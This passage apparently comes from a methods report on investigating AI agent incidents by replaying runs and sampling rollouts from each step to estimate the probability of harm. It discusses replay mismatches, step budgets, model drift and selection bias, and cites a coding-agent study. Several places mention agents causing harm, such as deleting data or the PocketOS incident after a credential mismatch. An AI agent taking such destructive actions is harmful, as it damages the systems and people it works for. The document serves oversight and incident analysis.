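Shen and colleagues rebuilt each state by running the recorded commands again in a fresh container. After every command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record, ignoring differences in details such as timestamps and temporary file names. They dropped a run at the first mismatch. Seventy of the 94 runs passed. Most of the other 24 failed because a command printed something that varies between executions, such as a random token or the order of items in an unordered collection. The median first mismatch came at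 step 17.

Dropping these runs may bias the sample. Among the 64 failed runs selected for the study, 90% of the runs that hit the 100-step limit passed, compared with 66% of the runs in which the agent submitted a fix. Runs that hit the limit therefore rose from 31% to 38% of the sample. Restoring the original proportions changes the main result, the share of abrupt failures, only from 36% to 37%. But this adjustment can't correct for differences within each group. In 14 of the 24 dropped runs, the first mismatch came at a Python script or a test run, so the sample may underrepresent agents that tested their work more.

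The bias could be larger for harmful acts, because the runs that are easiest to replay may be the least dangerous ones. The coding agents worked in containers without network access, whereas an agent that sends emails or changes a live service has effects that nobody can undo. Operators can make later investigations easier by saving the state of the environment after every step. When investigating a single incident, the investigator cannot drop the run, so they should report any mismatch and run rollouts from both plausible versions of the state to see whether the mismatch matters.

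Crashed rollouts cause a similar problem. Shen and colleagues excluded 178 rollouts in which the system had killed a process, most of them on one task where the natural but wrong fix creates an endless loop. They replaced these with new ones, which can only raise the estimated success probability. Counting all crashed rollouts first as harmless and then as harmful bounds the effect. If 6 of 24 completed rollouts are harmful and another 8 crashed, the harmful fraction of all 32 lies between 0.19 and 0.44.

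### The shrinking step budget

Rollouts from later prefixes have fewer steps left. The definition of p(t) includes this limit, so the shrinking budget isn't an error. But p(t) can change just because the agent is running out of steps, and that change can look like the result of something the agent did.

In the coding study, 31% of the first agent's 15,576 rollouts exhausted their budget, and all of these counted as failures. The share was 6% for rollouts from runs in which the agent had originally submitted a fix, and 62% for rollouts from runs that had originally hit the limit. The weaker agent exhausted its budget in 58% of its rollouts, above the acceptable maximum of 35% that Shen and colleagues had set.

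In the full-budget control described earlier, the largest drop moved later in four of ten runs and never earlier. In two of the four it moved to the last step, because those runs had ended at the limit and the agent could still have succeeded from a late prefix if given a fresh 100 steps. The other two moves are harder to attribute to the budget. In the Matplotlib run, the drop moved from step 6 to step 41, although rollouts from step 6 already had 94 steps and the original run took only 57. Noise at K = 8 is at least as likely an explanation, and a drop at step 6 could move only a few steps earlier. The evidence from the weaker agent is firmer, since its largest drop moved later in all ten runs.

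A shrinking step budget can lower or raise the late part of the curve, depending on the harm. If the harm requires an action, such as a deletion, a rollout that runs out of steps usually counts as harmless, so the shrinking budget lowers the late part. If avoiding the harm takes work, such as restoring a backup, the shrinking budget raises it. The effect will usually look like a ramp, because losing one step changes only the rollouts whose outcome depended on that step. The investigator should record how many rollouts run out of steps at each prefix, and run extra rollouts with the full budget on either side of a suspected jump. If the jump remains in the extra rollouts, the shrinking budget didn't cause it.

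### Drift between batches of rollouts

The binomial variance assumes that all rollouts from a prefix share one harm probability. Suppose instead that this probability varies from batch to batch with variance v, and that the investigator runs all K rollouts from a prefix as one batch. The variance of the estimate is then

p(1 − p)/K + v(1 − 1/K).

The first term shrinks as K grows, but the second approaches v. The table uses p = 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05 between batches. Its last column gives the chance that a test at the nominal 5% level finds a difference between two prefixes with the same average harm probability.

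| K | Binomial standard error | Actual standard error | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.162 | 0.169 | 6% |
| 32 | 0.081 | 0.095 | 9% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.068 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.052 | 59% |

Server load may cause drift because the numerical result for one request can depend on which others share its batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *DiFR* (2025) adds differences in graphics processors and software versions as possible causes. These tiny numerical differences probably leave the harm probability almost unchanged when rollouts are already sampled at random. A new version of the model is a bigger risk. Temkit notes that some of Anthropic's model names carry no date, so the same name may later refer to a silently updated model. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies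 a system fingerprint for tracking changes. The investigator should save that fingerprint, or the exact model version, with every rollout.

The order of the rollouts also matters. If the investigator works through the prefixes from first to last and the provider updates the model halfway, the curve may shift at the prefix where the update happened. The investigator could not tell this shift from a real jump using the counts alone. It is better to run K rounds, each with one rollout from every prefix in a new random order. An update then affects all the prefixes about equally, so its effect largely cancels out of the differences between them.

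To check for extra variance, the investigator can run two batches from each prefix at different times, square the difference between the two counts, and divide by the binomial variance of that difference. If there is no extra variance, these ratios should add up to about the number of prefixes. Shen and colleagues' repeated measurements showed no obvious extra noise, and the ratios add up to 8.5 for the 15 prefixes with any successes. But the models were open-weight and ran on a server with frozen settings, so this is only weak evidence that a commercial service would add no extra noise.

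Restarts from step 0 should also reproduce the rate at which the agent causes harm in ordinary runs. If that rate is close to zero, it may stay there even when the model has changed, so this check can miss drift. Rerunning the same prefix at the beginning, middle and end of the work is more sensitive if its harm probability is near 0.5.

### Runs and tasks chosen for their results

Anything chosen for an extreme measurement tends to look less extreme when measured again. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks 20 times each, and the harm probability is 1% on every task. About 18% of the tasks will have at least one harmful run, and the observed rate on those tasks will average 5.5%. An investigator who used that figure as p(0) would start the curve far too high. The estimate of p(0) should use only fresh rollouts, not the runs that prompted the investigation.

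In the restart check by Shen and colleagues, 39% of fresh attempts succeeded, against a predicted 45%. They restarted a run only if the success rate of the original attempts exceeded the estimated chance of success from continuing by at least 0.10. In 13 of the 30 restarted runs, the gap was already that large at step 0, where it was probably mostly noise. Fresh attempts succeeded 26% of the time in those 13 runs and 49% in the other 17, while the prediction for both groups was 45%. The whole shortfall therefore comes from the runs where selection was strongest, which suggests that selection caused it, since drift in the server would probably have lowered both groups. The 13 runs come from only seven tasks, so the size of their shortfall is uncertain.

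Selecting tasks by a noisy pass rate can also bring in runs with almost nothing to explain. One Django task (django-12325) qualified for the study with two successes in eight attempts, but none of 24 fresh attempts succeeded. If the true rate were 25%, 24 straight failures would happen about once in 1,000 times. The fitted curves for the task's three runs start at success probabilities of 0.05 to 0.07, yet the procedure classified two of the runs as abrupt failures, one with C = 1.00. Measuring p(0) again before choosing the runs would probably have excluded this task.

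### Steps the agent was certain to take

As noted earlier, a flat stretch can hide a step that the agent was going to take anyway. The curve also understates a step that the agent was merely likely to take. Suppose the agent takes a particular action with probability π, and harm then follows with probability A. If it does something else, harm follows with average probability O. Before the step, the harm probability is πA + (1 − π)O. When the agent takes the action, the harm probability therefore rises by

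A − [πA + (1 − π)O] = (1 − π)(A − O).

The jump in the probability of harm at an action is the difference the action makes, multiplied by the chance that the agent would have done something else. If the chance of harm is 1 after a delete call and 0.10 otherwise, but the agent makes that call 95% of the time, the jump is only 0.045. Mahale recommends checking how often resampling changes the action when interpreting a zero effect.

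The investigator can use the existing rollouts from prefix t − 1 to count how many begin with the recorded action. If all of them do, the investigator has to intervene to find out whether the step mattered, for example by blocking a delete call and running rollouts from there. The result then describes what the agent does after the intervention, not what it would have done without one.

A jump shows where this agent's prospects changed, but it does not show what the agent knew or intended. In Mahale's toy run, the largest jump comes from a coin flip. In the coding study, the agent only read something in 81% of the steps with the largest drop, compared with 75% of all steps. Shen and colleagues suggest that the agent had often adopted a wrong diagnosis at such a step, but they based this on the transcripts, because the curve would look the same if the file had been misleading.

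The environment can also cause a jump. In the PocketOS incident, the risk may have risen when the agent ran into the credential mismatch, before it had decided anything. An investigator can separate the environment's effect from the agent's by repeating the recorded action several times in the restored environment and running rollouts from each result. If the harm probability varies between the results, part of the jump came from the environment's response.
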